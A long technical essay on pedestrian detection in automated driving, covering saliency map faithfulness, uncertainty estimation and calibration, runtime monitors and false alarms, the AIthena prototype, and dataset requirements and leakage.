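A saliency map can look right even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues showed this in 2018 by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. As Petsiuk and colleagues recount, the maps from some widely accepted methods hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the model. Someone who sees a pedestrian's outline in such a map may conclude that the network recognised her. D-RISE passed this check, because its maps became unintelligible when the weights were randomised. Beemelmanns and colleagues don't report the same check for their attention maps, though it would take little effort to run.

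Masking tests have a different weakness, which is that an image with grey patches or a point cloud with square holes is unlike anything in ordinary training data. If the score drops, the detector may have lost important evidence, or the masking may have confused it. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that this problem affects even improved versions of these tests, and that different tests often rank the same methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outscored leading methods on existing measures.

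Masking tests are also sensitive to choices such as the size of the hidden regions and what replaces them, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans. The study also cites evidence that filling regions with a fixed value, as Beemelmanns and colleagues did with the average colour, can distort the comparison.

Their comparison partly controls for this because every method hides the same amount of input at each step, so strange inputs alone are unlikely to explain the difference between 12.22 and 52.19. But random masking scatters its holes and leaves much of a person's outline intact, whereas masking guided by a saliency map tends to remove whole regions. Grad-CAM masking also removes whole regions, so the smaller gap between 12.22 and 17.34 is more informative. Repeating the test with a different filling would show how much of that gap depends on the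 grey patches.

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, tested D-RISE saliency maps on a fixed camera detector, using 300 detections from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. Florez-Zela hid pixels in order, starting with the most salient, and measured the area under the curve of the detector's response. A smaller area should mean a more faithful map.

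The area depended heavily on how strong the detection was before any pixels were hidden, with correlations of 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. In PIE, the average area was 0.083 for the third of detections with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. A weak response has less room to fall, so its curve encloses a smaller area even if the map is no better. The smaller areas therefore don't show that the detector's weakest detections had the best explanations.

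Florez-Zela then compared only detections of similar strength. In the middle of the strength range, the area was still 0.034 to 0.048 larger in PIE than in JAAD, so the maps' faithfulness appeared to differ between the datasets. The result is for one detector, and hidden differences such as lighting or occlusion might account for it. The absolute areas are also hard to interpret, because the largest fraction of pixels removed is 0.5 in the paper's text but 0.3 in its table of settings. Even so, his advice to validate explanations separately for each operating domain before using them in a safety case seems right. The nuScenes results for CMT are averages over the whole dataset, so they don't show whether its attention maps are equally faithful at night or in rain. A test of this would have to allow for CMT's lower scores in those conditions.

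### What engineers can do with an explanation

Even a faithful map doesn't show that the output is right. If a detector mistakes a life-sized photograph on a bus shelter for a pedestrian, a faithful map will highlight the photograph. In a real example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a detector labelled a television as a microwave, and the maps traced the error to the surroundings. These explanations are most useful to someone who already knows or suspects that something is wrong.

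Saliency maps can reveal when a detector relies on a spurious cue. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on a large image collection after adding a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around each fire hydrant and stop sign. On images without dots, mean average precision fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. When the researchers moved the dot onto empty background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot as the cause. Averaging the maps for many hydrants also produced a bright spot in the corner, which an engineer could have noticed without knowing about the dots. The same kind of average over pedestrian detections might expose a detector that relies on zebra crossings.

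After an incident, engineers can run slower methods on the recorded data if they have kept the exact version of the model. D-RISE is particularly useful here because it can be applied to objects that the detector missed. The investigator specifies the box that the detector should have produced, and D-RISE generates a map of the image regions that support it. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a detector failed to report a backpack, yet the map highlighted its straps. This suggests that the network detected the relevant features and the failure occurred at a later step. For the Tempe crash, such maps might have shown why the label switched between vehicle, bicycle and other, but they would not have shown that the tracker discarded the woman's history each time it changed.

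Kuznietsov and colleagues distinguish five roles for explanation in automated driving:

- Interpretable design builds the network around concepts that people can follow, such as typical pedestrian shapes.
- A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a complex one. One example predicts a detector's score from the conditions in the scene, which helps engineers see which conditions cause trouble.
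- Interpretable monitoring checks outputs while the car is driving. One traffic-sign monitor compares the current saliency map with a stored map for that type of sign.
- Auxiliary explanations are by-products of the model's own calculation, including attention maps and other heat maps.
- Interpretable validation generates difficult behaviour by other road users in order to test the car before it is deployed.

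Their proposed framework, SafeX, combines the first four. Each part of the driving system supplies explanations, and a separate monitoring system checks the outputs and answers users' questions. If a monitor reports behaviour it can't verify, a simpler, interpretable function may take over. SafeX is an untested concept, and its monitors use computing time and can miss unsafe outputs if they are too simple.

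In this scheme, the attention maps from CMT are auxiliary explanations. The review concludes that such explanations usually don't reveal enough about a model's decisions to improve safety by themselves, and it found no user studies of them. Beemelmanns and colleagues have gone further than most by measuring faithfulness for lidar and cameras together, a combination that the review found largely unexplored, and by showing the maps live in a test vehicle. But a person still has to watch the maps. To use attention as an automatic monitor, developers would have to specify which patterns count as abnormal and measure how often those patterns precede an error.

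Explanations also can't provide a failure rate, which requires counting missed pedestrians among a known number of pedestrians, in conditions that resemble actual use. In the hydrant experiment, the maps showed that the dot caused the errors, but measuring the 11% drop in precision required a labelled test set. An engineer could look at a thousand attention maps from CMT and find them all sensible, yet learn little about the people it failed to detect, because the software discards low-confidence queries before it draws the map.

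## Measuring the model's uncertainty and using it while driving

A planner needs a measure of how reliable each detection is. If the detector can locate a pedestrian only to within a metre, the car should leave her more room than if her position were known exactly. The confidence score on each box estimates whether the object is there but not how far off its position may be, and the score itself may be too high or too low. Engineers can add estimates of the position error and use labelled data to correct the scores, but the car then has to respond sensibly to the result.

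### Noisy input and missing knowledge

A detector can be uncertain because its input contains too little information. When a single lidar beam strikes a pedestrian 40 metres away, many positions and sizes fit the echo equally well, and even a perfectly trained network could not determine which are correct. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. More training data won't remove it, though a better sensor or a closer view may.

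Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. Suppose a camera has a sharp view of someone in a wheelchair, but the training set contained almost no wheelchairs. The network has no reliable basis for interpreting the image, even though the image contains all the necessary information. The remedy is more training examples of wheelchairs rather than a sharper camera.

The car may need to slow down in either case, but engineers need to know which kind of uncertainty they are dealing with before they can fix the cause. Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) note in *OCCUQ* that it is often impossible to separate the two. Thick fog, for instance, removes information from an image and also makes it unlike the training images.

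### What the main methods capture and cost

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately. Their outputs tend to be similar on familiar input and differ on unfamiliar input, so the spread of the outputs indicates gaps in what the networks have learned. Each network needs its own memory and computing time. Networks trained on the same data can also have the same gaps and produce the same wrong answer.

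Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of outputs from one network. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. The Monte Carlo version also does this after training and runs the same input through the network several times, which saves memory but not time.

Single-pass variance prediction adds outputs that estimate the likely error in the network's other outputs. It requires very little extra computation and mainly captures noise in the input, because the network learns during training which kinds of input lead to large errors. That training does not ensure that the network will predict a large error for kinds of input absent from the training data.

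Feature-density methods measure how similar an input is to the training data. The network turns each part of a scene into a list of numbers called features, and engineers fit a probability distribution to the features from the training set. If a new input produces features that were rare in training, the network probably hasn't learned enough about that kind of input.

Heidrich and colleagues tried this on a camera network that divides the space around the car into 640,000 cells, all half a metre across, and labels each as empty or as one of 16 classes. They fitted one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class, which gives a feature list f the density

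p(f) = sum over classes c of π_c × N(f; μ_c, Σ_c)

where π_c is the weight of class c, and μ_c and Σ_c are the centre and spread of its distribution. A low density means an unfamiliar input.

The method fails if the network gives unfamiliar input features like those of familiar input. To make this less likely, Heidrich and colleagues limited how sharply the last part of the network could react to small changes and added connections that carry information past its layers. They assumed the rest of the network was sensitive enough to keep different inputs apart.

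They then compared clean nuScenes images with versions they had corrupted with effects such as fog, snow and missing cameras. The last column below gives the probability that a method assigns higher uncertainty to a random corrupted frame than to a random clean one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Time per frame | Memory | Corrupted frame ranked as more uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability of the original network | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB | 55.4% |
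| Monte Carlo dropout, 5 passes | 2.11 s | 7.1 GB | 63.0% |
| Ensemble of 3 networks | 1.26 s | 21.3 GB | 68.5% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 2.11 s | 35.5 GB | 69.6% |
| Feature density | 0.45 s | 7.1 GB | 80.2% |

Feature density did best and added only 0.03 seconds. However, even the original network needs 0.42 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers almost 6 metres, so the relative times are more useful than the absolute ones.

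A further problem with ensembles in object detection is that software must work out which boxes from the different networks describe the same object. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, found that this step often merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. With an ensemble of six networks, the mAP of their camera detector fell from 38.3% to 33.2%, and its confidence scores became slightly less accurate.

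### Predicting the error in a box's position

For CMT, the lidar-camera detector whose attention maps they had tested, Beemelmanns and colleagues chose single-pass variance prediction. The network outputs a position x̂ for each coordinate of a box's centre, and also u, the logarithm of the variance σ² that it expects around that position. If the true coordinate is x, the loss for that coordinate is

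loss = ½ × [(x̂ − x)² × e^(−u) + u]

Since e^(−u) equals 1/σ², the term (x̂ − x)² × e^(−u) is the squared error divided by the predicted variance. A large error therefore increases the loss more when the predicted variance is small. With this term alone, the network could lower the loss by predicting an enormous variance every time. Adding u prevents that, because u grows with the variance.

If the position is wrong by 1 metre, for example, a predicted standard deviation σ of 1 metre gives a loss of 0.5. Predicting 0.2 metres raises the loss to 10.9, whereas predicting 5 metres raises it only to 1.6. The loss therefore penalises overconfidence much more than excessive caution. Over many similar examples, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error.

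The loss treats the coordinates as independent, which is a simplification. A camera usually measures direction more accurately than distance, so its position errors are larger along the line of sight than across it. For a pedestrian ahead and to the right, that line is diagonal to the coordinate axes, and separate variances can't represent a diagonal spread of errors. For orientation, Beemelmanns and colleagues use the von Mises distribution, which is defined on a circle, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction.

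### Checking and correcting the confidence scores

Suppose a detector assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 boxes, but only 820 match real objects. Its confidence is 8 percentage points too high. A planner that used these scores as probabilities would account for 100 false detections when there were 180.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. To measure it, engineers sort boxes into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and calculate the detection expected calibration error:

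D-ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / n) × |average confidence in b − precision in b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b and n is the total. If the same detector also outputs 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 30%, and 200 of those are correct, that bin has a gap of 10 points and the D-ECE is 9 points.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling correct the network's confidence scores without retraining it. Both adjust the logit z, the network's raw output, which the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts into a confidence between 0 and 1.

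Temperature scaling: p = sigmoid(z / T)

Platt scaling: p = sigmoid(a × z + b)

Engineers choose T, or a and b, to make the labelled outcomes in a calibration set as probable as possible. In the example, a confidence of 90% has a logit of 2.20. Dividing by T = 1.45 gives 1.52, the logit of the correct confidence, 82%. But a temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, so it also raises the 30% boxes to 36%, although only 20% of them are right. Platt scaling can shift the scores as well as stretch or compress them. With a = 0.95 and b = −0.58, it maps 90% to 82% and 30% to 20%.

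Beemelmanns and colleagues measured a D-ECE of 11.60 points on CMT before calibration, 1.60 after temperature scaling and 1.02 after Platt scaling. Accuracy stayed at an mAP of 0.703 and an NDS of 0.729. Average precision depends on the order of the boxes, which both methods preserve when T and a are positive.

Calibration does, however, change what a fixed confidence threshold means. In the example, Platt scaling turns an original confidence of 0.43 into 0.30. If the system kept its threshold at 0.30, it would start discarding boxes with original scores between 0.30 and 0.43, some of which could be pedestrians. Engineers therefore need to choose the threshold again after calibration.

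Beemelmanns and colleagues also corrected the predicted position errors by dividing each standard deviation by a fitted constant. If the standard deviations are right, about 68% of true positions lie within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. The average gap between expected and observed percentages across all such intervals fell from 1.19 to 0.78 percentage points for position and from 7.32 to 6.73 for orientation. The uncertainty estimates for position were already good before the correction, and those for orientation improved little.

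A D-ECE of 1.02 is a strong result, but it covers only the boxes that the detector reports with a confidence of at least 0.3. It doesn't account for pedestrians without a box, so a perfectly calibrated detector could still miss half the people on the road.

The average can also hide differences between conditions. If 12% of the boxes with 90% confidence come from night scenes, and 94% of the day boxes but only 61% of the night boxes are correct, the full set would still appear well calibrated. Beemelmanns and colleagues report a single D-ECE for CMT, with no breakdown by class or lighting.

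Most importantly, Beemelmanns and colleagues took both the calibration and test data from the nuScenes validation set, which they divided in sequence, using 30% to fit the constants and 70% to test them. Both parts come from the same two cities and the same sensor setup as the training data. The result shows that the correction works on similar data, but not that it would work in a different city, in different weather or on a different vehicle.

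### Calibration when conditions change

*Query2Uncertainty*, an earlier study by the same group, tested such changes directly. Beemelmanns and colleagues calibrated a camera detector and a lidar detector on ordinary nuScenes data, then applied ten simulated corruptions at three severity levels. They tried one correction for all objects and a separate one for each class. The table gives the D-ECE in percentage points, averaged over confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for CMT.

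| Calibration | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Platt, all classes together | 7.8 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Platt, each class separately | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Density-aware Platt, each class separately | 3.9 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 6.8 |

With separate Platt scaling for each class, corruption doubled the camera detector's error and tripled the lidar detector's, but calibration still helped considerably. The study's figures show ordinary calibration to be nearly useless under corruption only for the camera detector with one correction for all classes, although the study makes the claim more generally.

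Density-aware calibration, the study's own method, adjusts the correction according to how familiar each detection is. Its version of temperature scaling uses

T(q) = T × [1 + γ × tanh(s × d(q))]

where d(q) measures how far the feature density of object query q lies from the average in the calibration set, s is a fitted constant and γ limits the size of the adjustment. The aim is to make the detector less confident about unfamiliar objects. But Beemelmanns and colleagues fit s on ordinary data, so its effect in snow depends on an extrapolation.

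In the table, treating each class separately matters far more than adding density. Density makes a larger difference to isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that fits a rising step function to the scores. With one function for all classes, adding density reduced the lidar detector's error on corrupted data from 15.7 to 10.0 points.

The researchers also trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The error was 10.1 points without calibration, 6.3 with Platt scaling for each class, and 5.8 with density-aware Platt scaling. Density-aware isotonic regression had the lowest error, 3.6 points. This test is more realistic than simulated snow because the images come from real streets, but it covers only one pair of cities, and the sensors were the same in both.

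A well-calibrated confidence score may still not show how accurately a box is placed. Beemelmanns and colleagues used a measure that gave a box full credit only if it was in exactly the right place, and none if it was 2 metres away. With separate Platt scaling for each class, the camera detector's calibration error on ordinary data was 22.8 points on this measure, compared with 4.0 on the usual one. The scores were a fairly good guide to whether an object was near the box, but not to whether the box was in exactly the right place, so a planner also needs the position variance.

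*OCCUQ* shows a clearer benefit from adjusting the temperature to the input. With a fixed temperature, Heidrich and colleagues measured a calibration error of 2.8 points on clean images and 3.5 on corrupted ones. Varying the temperature with feature density reduced these to 2.0 and 1.7. An ensemble of five networks with the same adjustment did equally well on corrupted images but required several times the computation. These errors are averages over cells, most of which are presumably empty, so they may be a poor measure of calibration for pedestrians.

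### From an alert to a slower car

To act on uncertainty, the car needs a runtime monitor, a check that runs alongside perception and looks for signs of error. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman's *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* reviews monitors that use the raw sensor data, values inside the network, its final output or a combination of these.

A simple monitor raises an alert when calibrated uncertainty exceeds a limit. But if it checks only the detector's boxes, it can't react to a pedestrian the detector missed. Occupancy networks partly avoid this problem because they can attach an uncertainty to every cell, including cells they label empty.

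Other monitors detect unfamiliar input. Feature density can reveal that an image is unlike the training data even when the network's confidence stays high. Such a monitor does not have to identify the problem, so it is useful in conditions that engineers did not anticipate.

The vehicle can also check whether the output is plausible. If a tracker has been following a pedestrian across an open road and the detector suddenly detects no one, one of them is probably wrong. Disagreement between sensors can be a similar warning. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that these checks need enough correct results to expose the wrong ones.

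Such a check might have helped in Tempe. The software had changed the woman's label twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 80 metres away from her, almost twice its stopping distance. A monitor that slowed the car after repeated label changes could have intervened then, but it would also have slowed the car for many harmless objects with unstable labels.

The review covers two further approaches. One trains a separate model to predict when a performance measure such as average precision is likely to drop, since the car can't calculate the measure on the road without labels. The other compares the present situation with the system's past experience in similar conditions.

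An alert is only useful if the car has a safe way to respond. Yatbaz and colleagues describe a handover to the driver at Level 3 and a minimum-risk manoeuvre at Level 4, in which the car reaches the safest state it can, often by stopping. A handover may work when fog thickens over a minute, but not in the 1.2 seconds available to respond to the pedestrian at 40 metres.

Milder responses can begin earlier. If the standard deviation of a pedestrian's sideways position is 0.3 metres, the planner can leave an extra 0.6 metres, which covers about 95% of the errors if they follow the predicted distribution. It can also match the car's speed to the distance at which detection is dependable. If tests show that this distance falls to 15 metres in fog, the car should drive no faster than 39 km/h on a dry road and 33 km/h on a wet one, given the delay and braking rates from the earlier stopping example.

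The planner also mustn't ignore an object just because the model's confidence in it is low. A 20% chance that a pedestrian is ahead may justify braking gently, even if it doesn't justify an emergency stop. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in a fast lane with traffic close behind, and so can pulling over, as the San Francisco accident showed. Developers have to test these responses as carefully as the monitor that triggers them.

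### Missed alarms and false alarms

A monitor with a lower alert threshold catches more problems but also interrupts normal driving more often. Calibration makes the threshold easier to interpret but doesn't remove this trade-off.

The *OCCUQ* results show how severe the trade-off between missed corruptions and false alarms can be. Heidrich and colleagues report that the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over corruptions and severities, was 56% for feature density, 75% for the ensemble of five and 87% for Monte Carlo dropout. Even the feature-density monitor would not be good enough to control a car by itself under either of the two conventions researchers use for this measure. If corrupted frames count as the positives, a monitor that caught 95% of them would also raise an alarm on 56% of clean frames. If clean frames count as the positives, a monitor that gave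 false alarms on 5% of them would miss 56% of the corrupted ones.

Feature density often detected a problem in the frame as a whole, but it was much worse at locating the affected part of the scene. When the researchers corrupted only the front camera and compared uncertainty region by region, its false positive rate was 94%, compared with 95% for guessing.

These figures measure how well corrupted images are detected, not how well perception errors are. A network may detect every pedestrian in light snow yet miss one in a clear image. To evaluate an error monitor, researchers would have to compare its alerts with labelled perception errors, especially missed pedestrians close enough to affect how the vehicle should drive.

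False alarms are a particular problem because serious errors are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 95% of these errors but also raises false alarms on 5% of the other frames. In 100,000 frames, it would catch 95 of 100 errors and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. At ten frames a second, it would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If each one made the car brake hard, the monitor could cause more collisions than it prevented.

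Developers can reduce false alarms by having the monitor act only when a problem persists, for example after half a second of continuous alerts. But a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time, which uses up much of the 17-metre margin for the pedestrian at 40 metres. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe also reduced the distance left for braking.

A graded response is usually better than a single threshold. A weak alert could make the car ease off the accelerator and leave more room, which does little harm if the alert is false. Hard braking would require stronger evidence or an object directly in the car's path. Developers would still need to measure how often each response occurs and how many dangerous errors it catches.

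### The AIthena prototype

Beemelmanns and colleagues put their uncertainty estimates and attention maps into karl., a research vehicle at RWTH Aachen University. The car version of their detector receives points from two front-facing lidars. It keeps CMT's six attention layers and the variance outputs but uses a ground grid of 128 by 128 cells instead of 180 by 180. The researchers fine-tuned and calibrated it on data they had collected and labelled themselves.

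A dashboard screen shows the detected boxes with their uncertainty and overlays attention-based saliency maps on the three-dimensional scene. As Beemelmanns and colleagues show on their project page, the screen also displays the system's health and gives access to the dataset's Data Card and a Model Card, a similar document for the detector. An engineer in the car can therefore see when a detection is doubtful, check which lidar points received attention, and look up whether the training data covered such a scene.

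The detector took 24.4 milliseconds on average on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and 99% of runs finished within 28.8 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves about 40 centimetres in 28.8 milliseconds, which is a small part of the half-second delay in the stopping-distance example. These times exclude the sensors, planner and brakes, and the researchers don't give a maximum for the slowest 1% of runs.

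They switched off the camera branch to avoid synchronising and aligning the cameras, and because they had limited training data. They therefore did not test their claims about combining lidar and cameras on the vehicle. They also could not usefully test the sensor-contribution score there, since a detector with only lidar tokens gives all its attention to lidar.

The prototype shows that a detector can produce boxes, variances and attention maps fast enough for live display. Beemelmanns and colleagues don't give a calibration error for the car's version, and the nuScenes result of 1.02 doesn't apply to it because the sensors, training data and network are different. They also don't report any test in which the car slowed down or stopped in response to uncertainty.

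The prototype also relies on predicted variances, which mainly capture noise, rather than on a check for unfamiliar input. AIthena had developed such a check, called OCCUQ. *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the project's uncertainty method and lists as one weakness that it does not explain why a region is uncertain. Adding feature density to the car's detector would be a natural next step. In *Query2Uncertainty*, the simpler of two density estimators took only 0.58 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

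The AIthena project's *D5.2 Report on initial use case evaluation* assessed the partners' results separately and left their joint work to a later report, D5.3. That report has since been published. It covers all four of the project's use cases, including perception, and examines performance targets, limitations and conflicts between aims. In its announcement, the project says its methods are ready to contribute to future deployments, but it gives no rates for missed pedestrians or false alarms.

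## Specifying, checking and documenting the data

Before using a recall of 92% or a calibration error of 1 point as evidence of how a detector will perform on a road, engineers need to know what the test recordings contain, whether the labels are right, and whether the recordings were new to the detector. The most reliable way to check is to list what the data must contain, then compare the finished dataset with that list.

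### Turning an ODD into data requirements

A detailed public example is SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for its learned pedestrian detector. The developers kept the ODD very small: a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They grouped their data requirements under four properties that Ashmore and colleagues had proposed in 2021:

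- Relevance means that the data resemble what the system will meet. For example, every image must show the road from the camera's position on the car.
- Completeness means that the data cover the whole ODD. SMIRK's images must include pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, from all angles and partly hidden.
- Balance means that each relevant group has enough examples, including women and men, adults and children.
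- Accuracy means that the labels are right. Each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would.

That last requirement is strict. The pedestrian at 40 metres is 50 pixels tall in the nuScenes front camera and might be 15 pixels wide, so her box could be at most 1.5 pixels too wide. SMIRK's developers could meet this requirement because their simulator supplies the exact outline of every pedestrian, but a human annotator would struggle to.

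ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, has a longer list. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence requires that no information leaks between the training and test data, and temporality requires that the data are up to date. Developers derive the dataset requirements from the ODD and the AI system's safety requirements. They look for hazards in the dataset requirements, the dataset's design and the finished dataset.

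The specification also separates verification, which checks a dataset against its written requirements, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give the example of a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images would fail if only 9,500 were annotated. This requirement is easy to verify, but 10,000 annotated images of an empty motorway would meet it and could still be unsuitable for the intended use.

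For a car that has to detect pedestrians in a city at night and in rain, three more useful requirements might be:

1. The test set contains at least 300 different pedestrians at night in rain, within 60 metres of the car and at 20 or more places.
2. Annotators have drawn a box around at least 98% of the pedestrians visible within 60 metres.
3. Every test recording comes from a place at least 200 metres from the nearest training recording.

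The figure of 300 pedestrians follows from the precision engineers want. If the detector finds 90% of them, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or 3.4 percentage points. With 30 pedestrians it would be 10.7 points. To check the requirement, an engineer has to count people rather than boxes. At two annotated frames per second, someone who stays in view for 20 seconds has 40 boxes. Annotators usually give each person an identity number that stays the same between frames, so software can count those numbers. It can also compare the recording times and places with sunset tables and weather records. Someone should also look through a sample, because a pedestrian who disappears behind a van may reappear with a new number and be counted twice.

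To check the 98%, two people could relabel 500 randomly chosen frames without seeing the original boxes, and a third could settle their disagreements. They have to sample frames rather than boxes, because a pedestrian the annotators missed has no box. If the new labels contain 1,500 people and the annotators missed 45 of them, coverage is 97% and the dataset fails. The checkers may overlook some people too, so it helps to give them the lidar points and the neighbouring frames.

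To check the 200-metre separation, software can compute the distance between every test position and every training position. A separate comparison of the images can catch wrong coordinates and copied files.

### Why no dataset covers every combination

Suppose engineers describe each encounter with a pedestrian by only seven attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, lit street at night, unlit street at night | 4 |
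| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow | 5 |
| Distance | Under 20 m, 20 to 40 m, 40 to 60 m | 3 |
| Visibility | Fully visible, partly hidden, mostly hidden | 3 |
| Person | Adult, child, wheelchair user, adult pushing a bicycle or pram | 4 |
| Place | Crosswalk, junction without a crosswalk, elsewhere | 3 |
| Movement | From the left, from the right, along the road, standing | 4 |

These give 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 8,640 combinations. With 300 pedestrians for each, the test set would need almost 2.6 million different people, and the table still leaves out clothing, glare and dirt on the lens.

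Ordinary driving covers the combinations very unevenly. In nuScenes, 12% of frames are at night and 19% are in rain. If rain is as common by night as by day, only about 2% would have both, equivalent to roughly 23 of its 1,000 scenes. Simulation doesn't remove the problem. SMIRK's developers generated 4,928 scenarios by combining eight human figures with 616 movements, all in the same clear daylight. Adding the four kinds of light and five kinds of weather from the table would raise the total to 98,560.

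A common compromise is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. The table has 288 pairs, and one encounter covers 21 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen encounters can include them all. But a dataset that covers every pair can still miss a combination of three. The woman killed in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from a crosswalk. A dataset could include people with bicycles at night, people with bicycles away from crosswalks, and people away from crosswalks at night without including all three conditions together. Covering every set of three values would include such cases, but the table has 1,762 of these sets.

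Engineers therefore have to decide which combinations matter most. Abbaspour and colleagues describe one method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. This can reveal gaps such as "no pedestrians at night" and "wrong label for a partly hidden child". The method depends on the experts' judgement, so it misses any hazard that none of them thinks of. Engineers who deliberately include many rare cases in a test set also need to weight the results by how often each case occurs in use.

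### Filling gaps with simulated data

Simulators can supply rare combinations quickly. In *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to produce two labelled datasets, nearly a terabyte in total, in less than an hour. One covers ten minutes of simulated driving and contains 200,000 images and 3.1 million objects.

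Even labels generated by a simulator can be wrong. CARLA provides the position of every object but doesn't indicate whether a building hides it. If software labelled everyone in the camera's field of view, the test would penalise a detector for missing people behind walls. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore compare each object's distance with the distance measured by a simulated lidar or depth camera in that direction, and remove objects that are completely hidden. Abbaspour and colleagues mark label accuracy as "not applicable" to simulators, which seems too lenient.

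Hallyburton and colleagues also trained a camera detector on simulated views from vehicles. Its average precision for cars was 0.51 on similar views and 0.00 on views from fixed roadside cameras, whereas a lidar detector's precision did not drop. Many of the scores are exactly 0 or 1, which suggests small or easy test sets, and the results don't include pedestrians. Still, they show why SMIRK's developers specified the camera's position. If a new viewpoint can make a detector fail within a single simulator, moving from simulated to real images could also make it fail.

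Engineers therefore need evidence that simulated data are valid. To check simulated training data, they can train the detector with and without them and compare the results on real recordings of the missing condition.

Simulated test data are harder to validate. Engineers could recreate 200 real encounters in night rain in simulation and check whether the detector misses the same people at the same distances in both versions. They would need to compare individual encounters as well as averages, because a detector could find 90% of people in both versions but miss different ones for different reasons. A close match would give some reason to trust simulations of similar encounters that nobody has recorded. In a worked example, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest adding simulated scenes with hazardous shadows to the test set as "objective evidence" of safety, but without such a comparison, the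 results apply only to simulated shadows.

Real recordings can also become partly synthetic through anonymisation. According to CORDIS, AIthena was developing a tool that either blurs people's faces or uses generative AI to replace their faces or bodies. If test recordings contain replaced bodies, testers should check that the detector performs equally well on the originals.

### Annotation errors and leaks

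Many developers now have a model draft the labels and ask people to correct them. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a 33% to 36% reduction in manual work from one such model, with accuracy close to that of human annotators. However, the labelling model and the detector may miss the same people, which would inflate the detector's measured recall. Suppose the labels include 90 of the 100 pedestrians present, and the detector finds 81 of those 90 but none of the other 10. Its measured recall is 81/90, or 90%, but its true recall is 81%.

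Published label error rates would help but are scarce. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's open dataset against the nine properties and found no quantified label audit in the documentation of any of them. All three did well on integrity and traceability. The reviewers counted a property as addressed if they found even one supporting mechanism or document, so the gaps they report are hard to dismiss.

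They also found no evidence of independence between the training and test data in nuScenes or Waymo's dataset. Splitting a recording frame by frame causes the crudest kind of leak. If engineers assigned 70% of frames to training at random, a test frame would have a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having a training frame immediately before or after it. At two frames a second, the detector would in that case have trained on almost the same picture.

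The nuScenes split keeps each 20-second scene together, so frames from one scene don't end up in both the training and test data, but two scenes can show the same street. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Lilja and colleagues found the same locations across the training, validation and test data of both nuScenes and another dataset, Argoverse 2. Systems that draw a road map from sensor signals performed significantly worse when the training and test data came from separate areas. These results also cast doubt on some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best.

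The effect on pedestrian detection is probably smaller because pedestrians, unlike road layouts, move around. But a detector could still learn that a particular post on a particular corner is not a person. Training and testing it on data from separate areas would show how much this helps its score.

SMIRK's developers prevented another kind of leak by using each human figure in only one dataset. They used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for final verification. Their simulator had only one child figure, which they kept for verification, so the detector trained on no children, even though the requirements called for every type of pedestrian in the ODD. They would have needed a second child figure to make the datasets both complete and independent.

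### Who the detector misses

A detector may miss some groups of people more often than others. Lidar detectors are likely to miss children more often than adults, because fewer beams hit a shorter person. At 40 metres, the nuScenes lidar's beams are 90 centimetres apart, so an average of 1.9 beams hit an adult 1.7 metres tall and only 1.2 hit a child of 1.1 metres. Differences by skin tone or clothing are more likely with cameras, which depend on contrast with the background, especially in poor light.

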